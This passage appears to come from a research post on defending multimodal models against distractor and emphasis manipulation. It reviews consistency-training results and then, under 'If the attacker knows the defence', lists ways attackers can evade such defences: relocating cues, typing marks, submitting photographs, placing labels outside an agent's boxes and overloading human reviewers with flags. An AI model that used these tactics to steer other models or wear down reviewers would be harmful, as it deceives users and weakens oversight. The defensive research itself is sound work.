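Most of the interference seems to pass through the words of the prompt. In the middle layers, the model mixes irrelevant visual information into its representations of those words, which it then uses to produce the answer.

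Blocking these connections requires knowing which images are distractors. A defender could perhaps find the right patches to block for a tick in the margin, but this wouldn't work for a yellow background, because the patches that show it also contain the text.

Huynh and colleagues therefore trained the model to give the same answer with and without distractors. Their training minimises

error on the right answer + λ × average of KL(p₀ ‖ p_N)

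Here p₀ is the model's probabilities for the options with no distractors, and p_N is its probabilities with N distractors. KL measures how far p_N is from p₀ and is zero if they match. λ sets the weight given to this difference.

With five distractors, accuracy rose from 51.4% to 67.0%, counting a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly in every rotation of the options. Plain fine-tuning on the same examples reached 64.1%, so most of the gain came from training with distractors and about 3 points came from training for consistency. Accuracy without distractors also rose slightly.

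This is encouraging, but the distractors were randomly chosen whole images, and none suggested an answer. To train against emphasis, a developer would replace p_N with the probabilities for a marked copy. A model would meet that objective most safely by ignoring all marks, including the reviewer's.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, found this problem with written cues, such as "I believe the answer is B". They applied four methods of consistency training to two small language models. All four reduced the influence of wrong cues, but they reduced the influence of correct cues by about as much. Adjusting one method to account for whether the cue was correct mostly just weakened the effect.

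That may be because the prompt didn't indicate whether the cue was reliable. If training examples identified who made each mark, and some sources were more reliable than others, the model might learn which marks to trust. This is a guess, which Gupta and colleagues did not test. They also did not test images.

### If the attacker knows the defence

The training was also easy to get around. Gupta and colleagues put every training cue before the question. When they moved the cue to the end of the prompt, two of the four methods reduced wrong-cue following by less than a tenth. An attacker who knew where the marks were in a model's training images might likewise put marks elsewhere.

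Attackers can evade other defences in similar ways. If a system redraws documents in one style, an attacker can move their preferred claim to the end of the report. If it extracts the text, they can type a tick instead of drawing one, or submit a photograph, which has no clean text to extract. If an agent draws boxes around buttons, a site owner can keep the word "Advertisement" just outside the box. Someone who submits many documents can also weaken the restyling check by filling them with harmless colour until reviewers stop taking the flags seriously.

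I know of no test of a defence against emphasis edits in which the attacker could adapt to the defence. Even the results for extracted text in *Repeat-After-Me* come from images optimised against undefended models. In a fair test, the attacker would know how the defence works and be able to query the defended system, and the defence would be judged by the attacker's best attempt.

Defences can still make an attack harder to carry out or easier to detect. Once a system removes differences in colour and size, an attacker has to rely on order or add something, such as a typed tick or the word "Recommended". A reviewer can search many documents for that word much more easily than for suspicious highlighting.
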